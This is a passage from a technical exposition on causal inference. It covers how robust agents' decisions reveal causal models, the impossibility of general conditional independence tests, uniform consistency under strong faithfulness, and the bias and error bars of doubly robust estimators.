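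- the variables have finitely many values and include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them all;
- the decision does not affect the variables on which the utility depends;
- the best decision depends on how the variables are distributed;
- the agent makes the best decision after every "local intervention", which applies a fixed rule to a variable's value, such as setting it to 1, and after every random mixture of such interventions.

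The agent may be told which intervention has occurred. Under these conditions, in almost all such problems, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph and joint distribution of all the variables that affect the utility.

The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. In the earlier example of shoes and exercise, 80% of people would exercise if given shoes in the first system, where shoes cause exercise, but only 60% would in the second, where exercise leads people to buy shoes. Suppose an agent must guess whether a person exercises, without any information about them. It knows that with probability q somebody has stopped the person from exercising, and that otherwise somebody has given them shoes. The chance that the person exercises is 0.8·(1 − q) in the first system and 0.6·(1 − q) in the second. The best guess switches from "yes" to "no" when this chance falls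 below one half, at q = 0.375 in the first system and at about 0.17 in the second. An observer who sees where the agent switches can therefore work out what share of people would exercise if given shoes.

The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and the utility depends only on the outcome's mean. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model and may miss weak arrows. For small losses of utility, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the loss. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good approximate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such interventions.

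The agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its decisions across all the interventions contain the same information as one. The theorem does not show that the agent stores this information as a graph or reasons with it. The requirement is also demanding, because the agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including the target. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to reveal only part of the model.

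*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the condition that decisions leave the environment unchanged. This version covers agents such as a factory robot that moves objects and uses tools. The paper also gives an algorithm for extracting causal knowledge from the decisions of such agents.

The theorem does not make causal models easier to learn. Someone with only a survey of shoes and exercise cannot tell which causes the other, so no training method can guarantee good guesses after somebody hands out shoes. Richens and Everitt likewise conclude, for machine learning in general, that if the training data and the learner's other assumptions do not determine the causal model, no algorithm can guarantee good decisions after every one of these interventions.

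## How much can a finite sample show?

Most of the results so far assume that the learner knows the joint distribution exactly. A real learner has only a sample, perhaps of a few thousand units, and must use it to judge whether two variables are independent or how large an effect is. When the functions are unrestricted, a learner who knows the exact distribution can answer some questions that can't be settled from any finite sample, however large.

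### Testing conditional independence

A test of whether X and Y are independent given Z can wrongly reject independence when it holds, or fail to reject it when X and Y are dependent given Z. A test has level 5% if it makes the first error at most 5% of the time. Its power is the probability that it detects a given dependence. A test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time has a level of 5% and a power of 5%, so a useful test needs more power than that.

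When Z is continuous, no useful test of conditional independence exists without further assumptions, as Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. If a test has level α for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, its power is at most α against every continuous distribution in which they are dependent given Z. This is true at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

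Ordinary independence is much easier to test than conditional independence. Shuffling the values of Y among the units destroys any link with X, so repeated shuffles show how strong an association can arise by chance. If Z has only a few values, the learner can shuffle Y within each group of units that share a value of Z. But with a continuous Z, no two units share a value, so the learner has to compare units with similar values, and unrestricted functions allow those units to behave completely differently.

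He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, give an example. Let C be standard normal, let D be the thirtieth decimal digit of C, and let

A = D + A′,  B = D + B′,

where A′ and B′ are independent standard normal noise. These are legitimate structural equations for the graph A ← C → B. A and B have a correlation of about 0.89, and they are independent given C because C determines D. But a learner who doesn't know about the thirtieth digit sees a strong dependence that C does not seem to explain.

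Shah and Peters use the same trick in their proof. They start with any distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z. They cut Z off after many digits and write the digits of X after them. The new Z is almost the same number as before, but it now contains X, so X gives no further information about Y once Z is known. A test that often rejects independence for the original data will also often reject it for the new data, where X and Y are independent given Z. A test could be designed to detect one particular way of encoding X in Z, but there are many others, and the test will give the wrong result for at least one of them.

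The theorem also covers tests of whether two conditional distributions are equal. It therefore applies to invariant causal prediction, whose error guarantee requires a test with a valid level.

### What smoothness restores

A learner can regain power by ruling out some distributions in advance. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists the usual ways to do this: assume a parametric model, know or accurately estimate the distribution of X given Z, restrict the shape of the relationships, or assume smoothness. If the distributions of X and Y given Z change slowly with Z, the learner can group units with similar Z and shuffle the values of X within each group. A learner who knows the distribution of X given Z can instead draw artificial values of X from it and check whether the real values are more closely related to Y.

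Shah and Peters propose a regression-based test. The learner predicts X and Y separately from Z, multiplies the two prediction errors for each unit, and checks whether the products average to zero. Under mild further conditions, the test has approximately the right level in large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. The test misses any dependence that averages to zero across values of Z, such as a positive covariance at half the values and an equal negative one at the other half.

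Suppose that X and Y are independent given Z, that their noise has variance 1, and that the regressions of X and Y on Z both miss the same pattern in Z, with a typical error of 0.1. The products of the residuals then average 0.01 instead of zero. If the regressions don't improve as the sample grows, a test designed for 5% false positives gives about 6% with 1,000 observations, 17% with 10,000 and 52% with 40,000.

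He et al. trace the frequent false positives of a popular kernel-based test to errors of this kind. If the learner knew the relevant conditional means exactly, a version of that test would have a valid level at every sample size and would eventually detect any dependence. They also find that adapting the test to how the dependence varies with Z improves its power but tends to produce more false positives.

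### Pointwise and uniform guarantees

Many statistical methods have only a pointwise guarantee. For each distribution, the method's error rate reaches the promised level as the sample grows, but the sample size needed depends on the distribution, which the learner does not know. A uniform guarantee gives one sample size that is large enough for every distribution the assumptions allow. Only a uniform guarantee supports a statement such as "with 5,000 observations, the false positive rate is at most 6%".

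Even the t-test for a mean has only a pointwise guarantee if the learner assumes no more than a finite variance. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that no test of conditional independence can do as well as the t-test, with a pointwise level and power that approaches 100% against every dependence. Any test with pointwise level α has power barely above α against some dependent distributions, however large the sample gets, even among distributions with smooth densities. The question had been open, and the paper describes two published claims that implied such a test exists, both with incorrect proofs.

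Sutherland also shows what a pointwise guarantee can still offer. Let Δ measure conditional dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, and choose a threshold δ. There is a test whose probability of rejecting independence approaches

α + (1 − α) · min(1, Δ/δ).

With α = 5%, δ = 0.1 and a large enough sample, the test detects a dependence of 0.1 or more almost every time, and a dependence of 0.02 about 24% of the time. Lowering δ towards zero as the sample grows would make the test eventually detect every dependence, but the false positive rate would then keep returning to nearly 100% for at least one distribution with conditional independence.

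### Paths that nearly cancel

Causal conclusions can lack a uniform guarantee even when testing independence is easy. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, consider cigarettes smoked in a year (X), later disease (Y) and unmeasured common causes (Z). All three are normal with variance 1, and the equations are linear:

X = a·Z + εX,  Y = b·X + c·Z + εY.

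The correlation between X and Y is b + a·c. With a = 0.9, c = −0.8 and b = 0.72, it is zero, although smoking has a large effect on the disease. Faithfulness excludes this exact cancellation. A learner who assumes faithfulness and knows that X and Y are uncorrelated can conclude that smoking does not cause the disease.

But faithfulness allows b = 0.73, which gives a correlation of 0.01. In a sample of 1,000 people, the correlation typically varies by about 0.03 through chance, so a standard test misses this correlation about 94% of the time. The learner then concludes that smoking is harmless. With 100,000 people, the test would usually detect a correlation of 0.01 but miss the correlation of 0.001 that results from b = 0.721. For every sample size, some faithful system leads the learner to the wrong conclusion.

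Robins and colleagues prove that every other method has the same problem, including Bayesian tests and methods that score whole graphs. If there may be hidden common causes, some procedures are pointwise consistent, meaning that they are right in the limit for each faithful system. But no procedure that ever reaches a conclusion is uniformly consistent, and no valid confidence interval for the effect shrinks to a point as the sample grows. The same difficulty arises without hidden causes if the causal order is unknown. For linear systems, the difficulty disappears if the learner knows the order and has measured all the common causes, because each possible arrow then corresponds to a single regression coefficient.

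### Strong faithfulness

One response is to assume that near-cancellations do not occur either. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012) defines this assumption for linear systems with normal noise. A system is λ-strong-faithful if every correlation that the graph allows to be non-zero, whether unconditional or conditional on any set of other variables, is larger than λ in absolute value. The linear running example, X1 → Y → X2 ← X3, meets this condition for any λ below 1/3, because its weakest such correlation is −1/3, between X1 and X3 given X2. If there are no hidden common causes, the usual search algorithms are uniformly consistent under strong faithfulness.

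Strong faithfulness also excludes weak arrows, so Zhang and Spirtes offer an alternative that allows them. It requires only that a small correlation between two variables imply a small direct effect. The learner then has to return "no conclusion" more often. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) limits a similar requirement to sets of three variables in which every pair is joined by an arrow.

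*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) shows that the usual defence of ordinary faithfulness, that exact cancellations have probability zero, does not extend to strong faithfulness. Suppose three variables have an arrow between every pair, with coefficients a12, a13 and a23. The first two variables are independent given the third if a12 = a13·a23. The coefficients that satisfy this equation form a curved surface with no volume, but strong faithfulness also fails close to the surface, and that region does have volume. Larger graphs have many such surfaces, and together the regions around them can fill most of the space.

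The next table shows how often strong faithfulness fails in graphs with ten variables when every noise term has variance 1 and the coefficients are uniform between −1 and 1. The figures for random graphs come from simulations by Uhler and colleagues, in which each variable had two neighbours on average. The last three columns give minimum failure rates from their formulas. Each sample size is the number of observations a standard test needs to detect a correlation of λ 80% of the time.

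| λ | Observations needed | Random graphs | Tree | Ring | Two variables linked to each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | nearly all | at least 61% | at least 99% | over 99% |
| 0.01 | 80,000 | about 90% | at least 9% | at least 37% | over 99% |
| 0.001 | 8 million | about 70% | at least 0.9% | at least 4.5% | at least 64% |

Strong faithfulness fails if at least one relevant correlation is too small, so the learner may miss a single arrow and still get the rest of the graph right. Real coefficients may also be larger than the simulated ones. When Uhler and colleagues excluded small coefficients, strong faithfulness held more often in sparse graphs, but not much more often in dense ones. Even so, a learner with a few thousand observations on ten variables has little reason to expect to detect every relevant correlation.

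### Many covariates and an unrestricted outcome

Even someone who knows the graph needs further assumptions. In the earlier job-training example, people with a degree (L = 1) are more likely both to enrol (A = 1) and to find work. The raw difference in employment rate between people who enrol and people who don't is 44 percentage points, but adjusting for L gives the true effect, 20 points.

Suppose we replace the degree with the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions, which have over a billion possible combinations. A random half of the combinations are "favourable", and people with favourable answers behave as people with degrees did before. The answers determine whose answers are favourable, so a learner that knows the exact distribution can adjust for them and get 20 points.

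If all combinations of answers are equally common, there is a 95% chance that no two people in a sample of 10,000 gave the same answers. A learner who doesn't know which combinations are favourable cannot distinguish such a sample from one in which the answers are irrelevant and the course really raises the chance of work by 44 points.

An enormous survey would contain enough people with each combination of discrete covariate values, but a continuous covariate has infinitely many possible values, so no survey could cover them all. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) draws on a 1997 result by Robins and Ya'acov Ritov that, with even one continuous covariate, no estimator of the average effect is uniformly consistent without further assumptions.

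The problem disappears if the learner knows each person's probability of enrolling, e, as in a randomised trial. The learner gives each person who enrolled the value Y/e, and everyone else the value −Y/(1 − e). The expected value of these is the average effect, whatever the outcome function. If e is always between 0.2 and 0.8, each value lies between −5 and 5. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded variables, then gives a 95% interval that is wide but valid at every sample size. It is plus or minus 13.6 points for 10,000 people and 1.4 points for a million.

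*Enough?* (2025), a reply to this argument, accepts the contrast between experiments and observational studies. But it objects that statistics alone cannot decide whether a trial is "enough", because that depends on how statistical work relates to larger institutions.

### The product of two errors

In an observational study, the learner has to estimate the enrolment probabilities. A doubly robust estimator combines them with estimates of the outcome. For the share of people who would have work if everyone enrolled, it is the average of

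m̂(L) + A · (Y − m̂(L)) / ê(L),

where m̂(L) is the estimated chance of work for people with background L who enrol, and ê(L) is their estimated chance of enrolling. If the learner fits both functions on separate data, the bias is the average of

(m̂ − m) · (ê − e) / ê,

where m and e are the true values. The bias is zero if either function is exactly right, and small if both are nearly right. This is the same product-of-errors property that Quinzan and colleagues use to select features.

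In the version with degrees, the correct answer is 60%. Suppose the learner's estimates of m are 10 percentage points too high in both groups and its estimates of e are too high by a tenth of their true values.

| Method | Estimate | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Average the estimated chances of work | 70% | 10 |
| Weight outcomes by the estimated chances of enrolling | 54.5% | −5.5 |
| Doubly robust | 60.9% | 0.9 |

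Even the small bias matters once the sampling error is also small. If the errors in the two functions stay the same as the sample grows, the usual 95% interval around the doubly robust estimate contains the truth about 94% of the time with 1,000 people, 79% with 10,000 and 5% with 100,000.

The sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/2), so the bias has to shrink faster, which it does if the typical error in each function shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). Whether this is possible depends on how smooth the functions are and how many covariates they have. If all we know is that a function of d covariates has a limited slope, the best possible error shrinks like n^(−1/(2+d)). With one covariate this is fast enough. With ten, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data. In general, reaching n^(−1/4) requires about d/2 derivatives, or five for ten covariates. Shah and Peters note that their test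 needs at least one of its two regression functions to be that smooth, and that more complicated estimators need less smoothness.

### Can a better estimator avoid the problem?

Suppose that a learner treats the two fitted functions as black boxes, knowing only that their errors are at most ε. Researchers call this setting "structure-agnostic" because the learner cannot use any smoothness or sparsity in the true functions. Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis (2025), in *It's Hard to Be Normal*, study it for the model

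Y = θ·T + f(X) + ξ,  T = g(X) + η,

where T is the treatment, X the covariates and θ the effect. Double machine learning, a standard doubly robust method, has an error of order ε² + n^(−1/2). Jin and colleagues prove that if the treatment is binary, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Essentially the same limit applies if η is normal, even if the learner knows its exact distribution.

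They also find an exception when η is independent of X and not normal, because a learner can then use the shape of η's distribution. With uniform noise, for example, their method reduces the ε² term to ε³, so errors of 0.1 contribute about 0.001 instead of 0.01. The normal distribution is the difficult case, as it was for finding the direction of a linear equation. But the gain comes from restricting the treatment's equation to additive noise, which a nonparametric structural equation model does not do.

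*Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation* (2026) derives the best possible rate when even unlimited data would not give the correct treatment function. *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models* (2026) describes earlier work that obtained faster rates for average treatment effects by assuming that the functions are smooth, in addition to the black-box error bounds.

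### What a valid error bar requires

A valid 95% interval contains the true effect in at least 95% of samples, for every system that the researcher's assumptions allow. To construct one, even with a known graph, measured confounders and adequate overlap, the researcher needs either the treatment probabilities or a limit on the bias from estimating the functions. The researcher can widen the interval to allow for a bias within that limit. For example, if the standard error is 1 percentage point and the bias is at most 1 point, an interval of plus or minus 3 points is wide enough.

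The limit has to come from knowledge of the subject, such as a reason to believe that the outcome changes gradually with age or that only a few covariates matter. Checking predictions on new data cannot supply it. In the questionnaire example, predicting a 72% chance of work for everyone who enrols gives a mean squared error of 0.20 whether or not the answers matter. That prediction is exactly right for each person if the answers are irrelevant, but if they matter, the true chance is 40% for some people and 80% for others, and the estimated function is typically off by 16 percentage points. *Perturbed Double Machine Learning* (2025) accepts black-box estimates of the functions but still relies on the analyst's assumptions about their structure to set one tuning parameter.

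A researcher who learns the graph from the same data needs a further assumption, such as strong faithfulness. Otherwise a near-cancellation can lead to the wrong graph, and the interval may then be narrow but far from the true effect.
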